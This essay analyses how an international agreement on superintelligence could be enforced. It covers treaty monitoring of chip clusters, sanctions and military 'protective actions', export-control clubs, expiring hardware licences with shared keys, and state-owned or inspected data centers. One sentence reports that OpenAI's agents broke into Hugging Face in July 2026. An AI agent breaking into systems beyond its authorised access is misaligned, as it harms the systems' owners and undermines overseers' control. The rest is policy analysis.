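Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. (The earlier five-year estimate for 16 chips assumed slower 16-bit arithmetic and more idle time.) Owners of small clusters above this limit would have to move them into larger, monitored data centers, but they would still own the chips and could use them remotely.

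National authorities would do most of the searching at home, starting with the largest clusters.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time it needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for monitoring | Useful ways to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About a day | Day 1 | Satellite images, sales records, mandatory reporting |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews with technicians |
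| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Inspections, sting operations |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Payments to owners, watching the black market |

The deadlines roughly match the times in the second column, so the authorities should reach a cluster of each size before it could finish a forbidden run. They are less consistent with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to find and register everything.

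A government's search for hidden chips can work against a company or a university, but not if the government itself is hiding them. Other countries would then have to rely on their own intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom members of the agreement would offer asylum. Scher and colleagues suggest, for example, visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data center, because the two use similar amounts of power. They think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Given how many chips have already been smuggled into China, sales records would probably miss many.

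At the monitored sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to see whether they got the same result. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could also rule out training. If the technical body could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

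The technical body would also monitor the factories that make AI chips, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, which few governments recognise as a state. Taiwan already accepts nuclear safeguards through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips.

### Sanctions and "protective actions"

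If a company broke the rules, its own government would deal with it under national law. A government accused of a breach would face a diplomatic procedure, with 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order a challenge inspection, which the host state would have to allow within 24 hours, though no state would have to accept more than 20 a year. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

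The council can also recommend what the draft calls protective actions. These include sabotaging a project through cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, bombing a data center. A member can act without the council's permission if it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is working towards superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It has to announce what it is attacking and when it will stop, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

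The draft bases this threat of attack on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which it stretches to cover attacks on a danger that does not yet exist. Many international lawyers would object to that. Scher and colleagues prefer to state the threat explicitly because they want it to deter, and because written conditions may limit its abuse.

### If the United States or China cheats

No article sets out what happens when one of the two founding powers breaks the agreement, but under the other provisions that power could presumably keep the council from acting. If American satellites photographed what looked like an undeclared data center in western China, Washington could ask for an explanation and then for an inspection. But an inspection needs the consent of the whole council, and China is one of its two members. Either power could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, and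 presumably also a finding against itself and a call for sanctions.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that relies on each power to watch the other and, if necessary, to act alone. Each would use its own intelligence services for verification, and the technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security.

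| Step | A company breaks the rules | The United States or China breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the rule | The treaty and the Executive Council | The treaty and the Executive Council |
| Detects a breach | National authorities and inspectors | The other power's inspectors and intelligence services |
| Declares it | National authorities | The other power, if the accused blocks the council |
| Decides the response | National authorities | The other power |
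| Carries it out | National police and courts | The other power's ministries or armed forces |

The draft's veto is better designed for training runs than for inspections and penalties. Either power can stop a training run by refusing approval, so disagreement leads to less training, much as one vote was enough to bring back the UN sanctions on Iran. When the two powers disagree about an inspection or a penalty, however, the veto protects the accused.

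An open breach would at least be easy to see, because a government would have to expel the other side's inspectors from its data centers. But the warning might be short. The table uses Scher and colleagues' assumed chip speed of about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second for each H100 and excludes preparation time.

| Size of run (FLOP) | With 100,000 H100s | With 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (the legal limit) | 3 hours | 17 minutes |
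| 10²⁵ | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 4 months | 12 days |

Nobody knows how large a training run superintelligence would need. If it needed 10²⁷ FLOP, a government with 100,000 chips would give its rivals four months to react. With a million chips, about 5 percent of the world's stock in May 2026, it would give them less than two weeks. The American consultants of 1946 had counted on a year or more of warning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and write that destroying the chips and the factories might lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but they chose to keep both so that people could keep using existing AI.

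It is also hard to believe that one nuclear power would launch air strikes on another. Under the draft, members would agree not to treat a measured protective action as aggression or retaliate against it, but a government that had just broken the treaty to get superintelligence would be unlikely to respect that clause. Hamilton's objection to coercing a large American state applies even more strongly here.

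The more likely response to a violation is to leave the treaty. In 2019 the United States left its agreement with Russia on intermediate-range missiles, citing Russian violations. In the model of Downs and colleagues, withdrawal is the ordinary punishment for cheating, and it can deter a state that values the treaty. But a government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would gain nothing by racing to build it, so its threat to do so would not be very credible. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a rival's secret project against the danger of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

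They mention stronger arrangements, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but leave these out of the draft.

### Countries that stay outside

The agreement would be much stronger against other countries. MIRI argues in a separate essay that a coalition with the United States, China and their close allies could keep nearly all advanced chips from countries that refused to join. Those countries' existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. Members could also ban imports of AI services from those countries, and would have to stop their own citizens from helping with banned research abroad. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers, and poorer ones would get help with the cost of monitoring.

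A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This condition is far stricter than the exit terms of most arms treaties, and a state leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to ignore it.

MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how other countries can deal with a state that seeks a dangerous technology. But sanctions did not stop North Korea, as MIRI acknowledges in its commentary on the draft treaty. A treaty meant to prevent even one case of superintelligence has to work better than the nuclear non-proliferation treaty did. Control of chips may be the stronger tool, because building an equivalent of TSMC is harder for a country than mining its own uranium. MIRI warns, though, that research in countries outside the treaty could slowly reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs.

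### An IAEA for AI and a chip club

In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the pope were among those who suggested an IAEA for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops the idea in some detail. Unlike MIRI's coalition, Belfield's agency would let companies keep building larger models, as long as they did so safely. It would set common standards, check whether countries and companies met them, and help spread the benefits of AI. National regulators would supervise the companies.

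The agency would start with light checks, such as whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Later it might monitor chips remotely and send inspectors into data centers. Belfield expects this to take a long time, since the IAEA didn't agree its standard inspection terms until the early 1970s. He contrasts his agency with a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for a body that would certify whole countries, as the international aviation organization does, rather than examine individual companies and data centers.

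Critics of the comparison with the IAEA have made three main points, and Belfield answers each:

- Governments do not agree on the danger of AI as they did on nuclear weapons in 1957. He replies that the leading states already see a threat to national security, and that testing new models will show how serious it is.
- Software is intangible, while uranium is not. He replies that training the largest models needs enormous buildings and very scarce chips.
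- The IAEA itself failed. He replies that most assessments consider it a success.

His second answer holds only until a model is finished, because anyone who gets hold of its weights can copy them. The third answer is fair to the inspectors but doesn't address what happens after they detect a violation, which the IAEA leaves to the Security Council.

Belfield would give the Security Council's enforcement role to a group of chip-exporting countries. Members of his proposed Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to sell large quantities of the best chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The nuclear treaty contains a similar rule for exports of nuclear material. Enforcement would therefore fall to the export control offices of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks the cooperation of this small group would be enough. Each nuclear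 item under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

Enforcement by exclusion has an advantage over UN sanctions because China and Russia cannot veto it. It can put pressure on countries that import chips, such as the Gulf states, but gives the other members little leverage over the United States. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is the more likely version, partly because of American export controls and fears of Chinese spying. Such an agency would exclude the country with the second-largest share of AI compute. He also wrote that most assessments found chip smuggling to be small and insignificant, but Epoch AI's later estimate for China contradicts this.

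*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing more of the enforcement before a breach occurs. Governments would be able to halt all training above a limit such as 10²⁵ FLOP. The paper compares its system to income tax, where an employer withholds most of the tax before paying wages and the tax office pursues whatever is still missing. Similarly, export licences, checks on buyers and limits built into the chips would prevent most forbidden runs, and regulators would seize illegal chips and fine data centers that got round these barriers. Prevention would leave fewer breaches to respond to, but seizing chips from an unwilling owner would still require a state's police and courts.

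### What governments did in 2026

No major government has adopted any of these plans. As of September 2026, about 20 countries and the EU backed the Finnish-led proposal for an international body on AI safety, but the United States, China and India did not. The supporters host little of the world's AI compute, so they could not enforce a limit on much of it themselves.

The same month, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. In its statement, Beijing referred more modestly to an AI dialogue.

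Scher and colleagues sketch six stages leading to and beyond their proposed agreement. In the first, the two powers declare that they will not be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. In the second, they set up secure lines between senior officials, tell each other where their data centers are, and give notice of large training runs. They negotiate limits only in the third. The incident channel resembles the secure lines in the second stage, but without the disclosures about data centers and training runs.

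At home, the US government chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce the accord. An auditor may detect a breach, but the accord gives nobody the power to penalise the company. It also does not apply to companies in China or Europe.

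### Whether the leading powers would agree

The leading powers would lose the most from a halt, and many people doubt that those powers have any incentive to accept one. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

A calculation shows when this objection holds. Suppose a government values winning the race at 1, losing it at −1, a halt at 0 and a catastrophe at −9, and that racing ends in catastrophe with probability *p*.

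| Choice | Value | Better than a halt if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Race with an 80 percent chance of winning | 0.6(1 − *p*) − 9*p* | About 6 percent |
| Race with an even chance of winning | −9*p* | (never) |
| Sign, then cheat while the other side halts | (1 − *p*) − 9*p* | 10 percent |

The leading country will refuse to sign if it puts the risk of extinction below about 6 percent, while a rival with even chances of winning would accept a halt at any risk. Between 6 and 10 percent, the leading country would gladly sign but then be tempted to cheat, at least if it expected to win without being caught. The agreement would hold without enforcement only if that country put the risk above 10 percent. The numbers are invented, and a government that counted extinction as far worse than −9 would sign at a much lower risk. Even so, the argument seems to be mainly about how dangerous national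 leaders think AI is and how sure they are of winning.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that many policies gain political support suddenly, and that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change leaders' minds. The events of 2026 only partly support this. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By the end of September there was a US–China dialogue and a voluntary accord, but neither country had accepted a limit on the AI it could train.

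Waiting for a worse incident might also make it much harder for the leading powers to check that each side is keeping to an eventual agreement. Scher and colleagues warn that each year of delay spreads more chips around the world, makes training cheaper and gives governments more reason to build secret data centers.

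## Giving an AI body enforcement of its own

Most plans for an AI agreement, including MIRI's draft treaty, leave the last step of enforcement to governments. Other designs would let an international body stop a forbidden project without asking any state for a new decision. They rely on limits built into chips, data centers the body owns, inspectors who can halt work, deposits paid in advance, or off-switches the body shares with its members. No government has adopted any of these designs for AI, and some need technology that does not exist yet.

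### Chips that stop unless someone renews them

An off-switch that waits for a signal is easy to defeat, because the owner can disconnect the chip from the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops unless it has recently received permission to run. It works in four steps:

1. A small circuit on the chip generates a new random number, which the owner passes on to whoever grants permission.
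2. That party signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. The signed number is a licence.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to the chip's allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the circuit stops doing a simple task that the rest of the chip needs, such as addition.

The number is different each time, so nobody can reuse a licence. Petrie would put thousands of these circuits on every chip, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging anything else. On an H100, 10,000 circuits would take up about half a percent of the area. The allowance also returns to zero when the chip loses power, so a thief who unplugged it would need a new licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes an earlier design that relies on firmware, the chip's built-in software, and would be quicker to introduce.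 But that design lets a chip store several licences, so stolen chips might run for some time.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the allowance in FLOP, which makes it a cap on use. How much a cap achieves depends on the number of chips. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second and a licence covers a week of full use, a thousand diverted chips could do 6 × 10²³ FLOP before they stopped, which is below the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft. A million chips could do 6 × 10²⁶, far above the limit. To keep them within it, their licences would have to expire about every 17 minutes. Expiry is therefore a good defence against smuggling, but at a large legal data center the body would also need to know what the chips were doing before it renewed their licences.

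### Three keys out of five

Whoever held the only signing key could switch off everyone's chips. Several designs therefore make a licence valid only if enough key holders sign it.

Suppose the United States, China, the EU, India and the international body each hold one key, and chips need a licence with three signatures to keep running. The body accuses the United States of running a forbidden project. The United States signs for its own chips and needs two more signatures. If China, India and the body refuse, it will have at most two signatures in total, and its chips will stop when their current licences run out. If the EU and India both sign, the chips will keep running, and China and the body cannot stop them.

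In general, if *k* of *n* holders must sign a renewal, *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it by refusing. Blocking renewal forces a shutdown when the current licence expires.

| Signatures needed, out of five | Refusals that shut chips down | What one holder can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Keep any chips running |
| 2 | 4 | Nothing |
| 3 | 3 | Nothing |
| 4 | 2 | Nothing |
| 5 | 1 | Shut any chips down |

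A threshold of three would also make it harder for some holders to agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for their own data centers, which Aarne and Petrie (2025) worry might happen in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. If the threshold were two, the United States and the EU could do this while the other three signed the new rules. A threshold of three would require at least one holder to sign both versions, because any two groups of three among the five holders share a member.

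Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on a veto over rule changes, because the others could otherwise combine against it. They would require every major power to approve a change but let a majority extend the existing rules, so that one state could not threaten to disable everyone's chips by blocking an extension. They also consider letting any one major state keep a chip running, so that disabling it would take a consensus among them. This would protect states from each other, but the United States could then always license its own chips.

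Four of the five holders in the example are governments, so the body's enforcement is only partly independent. The body could act alone only if it held enough keys to block renewal. But expiry changes what happens when governments do nothing. In the case of the ten states, a breach continues until someone acts to stop it, whereas chips with expiring licences stop working unless three holders agree to renew them. Refusing to sign requires no troops or customs officers, but it may still harm the governments that refuse, because the accused country can retaliate and their companies may rent its chips.

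### Which chip mechanisms are ready

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms in April 2026 and rated how close each was to use. The ratings are one engineer's reading of the published literature, and secret work may be further along. The ones that matter most here are:

- **Usable now:** inspections on site, export controls, and cloud companies suspending a customer's account.
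- **Near-term:** checking where a chip is by timing its replies to trusted servers.
- **Needing research and development:** tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip, built-in off-switches, and licences that the hardware enforces.
- **Speculative:** control of training runs by several parties' keys, for which no prototype exists.

Some of the technology is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 chip checks that its firmware is genuine and counts its own operations, though Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. Engineers have yet to settle how to store shared keys or what happens when a keyholder does not reply.

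Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. If work began in April 2026, the chips would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. By then, other countries may be able to make advanced chips without the locks. Ansari expects today's concentration in chipmaking to end in about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes such mechanisms, describes them as rough sketches that may not all be feasible, "much less desirable".

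### How a state could defeat the locks

The simplest way around the lock is to use chips without one, such as the millions already in data centers. A country with its own factories could also go back to making unlocked chips, although Aarne and Petrie point out that this would take time and give others a chance to react.

Breaking the locks one by one is hard even for a state. A well-equipped laboratory can cut open a chip and alter its circuits, but Ansari considers it implausible that anyone could do this to thousands of chips. The greater danger is that a government would get a company to build a weakness into a whole production run at the factory. To detect such changes, Aarne and Petrie propose picking one in a thousand finished devices at random and examining it in great detail. If a batch contained 1,000 altered devices, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or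 63 percent. With 10,000 altered devices, it would be almost certain. Inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration, and the factory's host state would have to let them take the samples.

Strong locks can also make cheating more tempting. In Aarne and Petrie's model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of two powers, winning an AI race is worth *w*, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*, and otherwise the first to cheat wins with probability *q*, cheating pays when

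*w*(1 − *p*)*q* > 1.

With *w* at 1.5 and *p* at 10 percent, a state gains from cheating only if *q* is above 74 percent. This threshold depends heavily on *w*, and falls to 56 percent when *w* is 2. If the agreement relies on monitoring alone, the other side can resume its own work as soon as it detects the breach, which keeps *q* fairly close to half. But if one power has secretly learned to defeat the locks on its chips, the locks will still block forbidden work on its rival's chips, which raises *q*. Aarne and Petrie conclude that monitoring without locks would probably be more stable, provided that detection is fast.

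### Data centers that belong to the body

If a body owned the data centers, its own staff could refuse to start a forbidden training run, so it would not need a licence system to stop one there. This would apply the 1946 idea of international ownership to computers. The body's enforcement would be fully independent, but only at its own sites. Governments would still have to ban large training runs everywhere else.

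The nearest existing example is EuroHPC, a joint undertaking of the EU and participating countries, which owns supercomputers in member states. The largest, JUPITER in western Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, roughly a thousandth of the world's AI compute. A German research center runs it, and EuroHPC's job is to provide computing to scientists and companies, not to police anyone.

A treaty can make an AI body's premises off limits to local police, as embassies and UN offices are. The host country can still cancel the staff's visas, send soldiers or cut the power, and a data center's backup generators usually have fuel for only a day or two. UN peacekeepers had guarded Egypt's border with Israel for ten years when Egypt told them to leave in May 1967. They were there with Egypt's consent, so the secretary-general withdrew them, and war broke out less than three weeks later.

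If the host cut the power, it would only stop the work, which is not dangerous if the body itself was doing that work. Seizing the site is more serious, because the host would get the chips and any model weights stored there. Expiring licences would limit how much the host could use the chips. If it seized 100,000 chips with a week's allowance left, it could do at most 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with them, and none if the chips lost power on the way. Aarne and Petrie also suggest hardware that lets a model's weights move only to other approved chips. Without such protection, the host could copy a finished model in hours and run it on ordinary chips, and no later shutdown would undo that.

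So ownership prevents misuse for as long as the host state tolerates the body. If the host seizes the chips, other states get a clear warning, and some delay if the chips are locked, but they would have to stop the misuse themselves.

### Inspectors who can stop work

Inspectors who live at a data center could notice a forbidden run much sooner than visiting inspectors. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now but says it is labour-intensive. Keeping two inspectors on duty around the clock at one site takes about ten people, allowing for leave. Watching only the 86 sites in Epoch AI's explorer would take about 860 inspectors, roughly 24 times the staff of the EU unit that evaluates AI models.

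Within countries, inspectors commonly have the power to halt work. An American meat inspector can stop a slaughter line, and the plant cannot legally sell meat without the inspector's mark. International inspectors have rarely had similar powers. One exception came in November 2002, when the Security Council let inspectors in Iraq freeze a site by banning all movement in and around it. In early 2003 the inspectors ordered Iraq to destroy missiles that flew further than the UN allowed. Iraq obeyed while an American army was gathering in Kuwait, and had scrapped about 70 of the missiles by the time of the invasion.

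A host state that did not fear an attack could ignore the order or expel the inspector, as North Korea did in 2002. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists inspections among the methods that need the suspected country's consent. That country could also move the work to a secret site. The paper mentions putting a data center underground, pumping its heat into a lake or river, or building it inside a power station to hide how much electricity it uses.

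Inspectors would have more power if each site's chips stopped working without a daily signature from a key the inspectors held. Expelling them would then shut the site down within a day. The host might try to seize the key, so it would be better to keep it abroad and have the inspectors only report each day that all was well. But engineers have yet to build chips that lock this way. Until they do, a resident inspector can give early warning, but a stop order works only if the company or the host government obeys it.

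### Deposits and shared benefits

A body could instead hold something valuable that a state loses if it breaks the rules. In 1981, after the release of American hostages in Tehran, Iran put $1 billion of its frozen assets into an account with a Dutch bank. When a tribunal in The Hague ruled in favour of an American company, the bank paid the company from this account without needing approval from any Iranian official. Iran had also promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. In the 1990s it let the balance fall below that level, and the United States had to go back to the tribunal because refilling the account still required Iran's cooperation.

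For AI, each state or company would pay a deposit, earn interest on it while it complied, and lose it after a breach. Suppose a state expects to gain $100 billion by cheating and thinks there is a 50% chance that the body will declare a breach. The deposit would have to be more than $200 billion to deter it. A deposit could deter a company that wants to train a slightly larger model than the rules allow, but none would be large enough to deter a government that expects superintelligence to bring it lasting military dominance.

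The forfeit is also not fully automatic, because someone has to declare the breach first and may then waive the penalty, as the EU did for Spain and Portugal. A simple trigger, such as refusing an inspector entry for more than 24 hours, would leave less room for discretion. The courts or government of the country where the bank is based could also block the payment. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, much of it held with financial institutions in their own countries. Many people thought that was justified, but a government that fears similar treatment will hesitate to leave a large deposit abroad.

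Access to the best AI models could also serve as a deposit, if the body ran them and could cut off a member that cheated. This threat would be serious for countries that cannot build such models, but weak against the United States or China. It also conflicts with Aarne and Petrie's suggestion to share leading models in a form that the giver cannot take back, so that weaker states can trust the arrangement.

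### Off-switches for the body and its members

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, combines several of these designs. Its international organisation would gather most of the compute for advanced AI at a few secure sites and develop the leading models there. Either the organisation or its member states could halt a dangerous project without waiting for the other.

The organisation would punish a member in stages, first withdrawing the most advanced models, then all advanced models, and in the most serious cases much of the member's computing power. Harsher measures would need more votes. Members themselves would also hold remote off-switches for the data centers, which about 30 percent of members could trigger together, though the proposal gives that figure as an illustration. As a last resort, a state with the means could bomb a data center, so the sites would be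 far from cities.

In an organisation with 20 members, six could switch off a project, so protecting it would take 15 votes, leaving only five opponents. That would make it difficult for a great power to shelter a project behind its allies, as Russia and China have sheltered Iran in the Security Council. According to the proposal, the threshold is also high enough to prevent abuse by a handful of states. This is doubtful, since six small countries could threaten to switch off the world's most advanced computers to win an unrelated concession.

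The proposal models its early institutions on the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up in 1952 under a strong executive called the High Authority. The High Authority could tax coal and steel companies directly. But in 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, the member governments refused its request for emergency powers over production.

If a host state seized the organisation's sites, the members would use their off-switches. These would have to be built into the chips so that the host could not simply disconnect them, which means they depend on the same unfinished technology. If the switches failed, the only option left would be to bomb the sites, and enforcement would depend on whether a government was willing to attack a host that might have nuclear weapons.

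The table compares the five designs when the host state itself is determined to break the rules.

| Design | What it does | Who carries out the last step |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring chip licences | Prevent the use of diverted chips; delay a state that can make its own | The chips, if enough key holders refuse to sign |
| Data centers owned by the body | Prevent misuse until the host seizes them; then give warning | The body's staff, and after a seizure other states |
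| Resident inspectors | Give warning; prevent a breach only if the chips need their approval | The operator or the host's police |
| Deposits and shared benefits | Deter smaller breaches, but do not stop one | A bank, if its host state allows it, or the body |
| Off-switches held by body and members | Prevent or delay, if the chips have working locks | The chips, and if they fail, armed forces |

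### The case against a powerful body

The most obvious objection is that those in control would abuse their power. A group with enough votes could slow down a type of chip that only one country uses, or demand a leading developer's technology in return for a licence. The usual safeguard is to require broad agreement for any new rule. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also requires that the hardware contain no hidden means of surveillance or control. China would be unlikely to trust an American company's assurance of that, so Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two security processors, one from each rival bloc, which must produce the same result.

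Aarne and Petrie would also keep the locks out of personal devices and let owners of small clusters run whatever they like. They want to ban certain abusive rules permanently, but concede that nobody knows how to write such a ban precisely enough for a chip to apply it.

A body that starts out neutral can also come under the influence of those it governs. Ansari warns that large AI companies could use control over compute to keep out competitors and academic researchers. The Multi-Sovereign strategy would limit the organisation's leaders to fixed terms, let a parliament dismiss them, and place the organisation under continuous national oversight. Its strongest safeguard is that member states could use off-switches to halt a project even if the organisation had been captured. But off-switches would not help if a captured organisation denied some countries the computing power it granted to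 others.

Mistakes could do as much harm as bad intentions. The kinds of chips that train new models also run existing ones, which hospitals and banks may depend on, and a faulty update or a false accusation could stop all of these chips. Petrie would make licences last for days, to leave time to fix a broken connection or even deliver licences by hand. Longer licences give more protection against mistakes, but also give a cheating state more time before its licences run out. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips whose rules have expired should fall back on a restricted mode that still runs approved models, though they expect this to be technically very difficult at first.

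The signing keys are another weak point. If a license requires any three of five keys, a thief with three could license any chip indefinitely, and destroying every copy of three would permanently disable all the chips. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several countries and using different keys for different batches of chips. Each backup protects against loss but gives thieves another target. Separate keys for each batch avoid this problem and limit the damage from any one theft.

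Finally, most countries own almost none of the hardware that such a body would control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud data centers, and only 30 of those offered the chips that AI needs. Countries without them rely on foreign companies, or on models whose weights anyone can download and run on ordinary computers. Gomes argues that if a body restricted such models without offering an alternative, users would turn to smuggled chips and unsupervised providers, and nobody could see what they were doing.

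Aarne and Petrie would give smaller states one collective vote on changes to the rules. The Multi-Sovereign strategy goes further by giving every member a vote on shutdowns and a share of computing power that reflects its population and need. Under its 30 percent threshold, enough countries without chips could together stop a project in the United States or China. Those two governments, which host most of the world's AI compute, are therefore unlikely to accept it.
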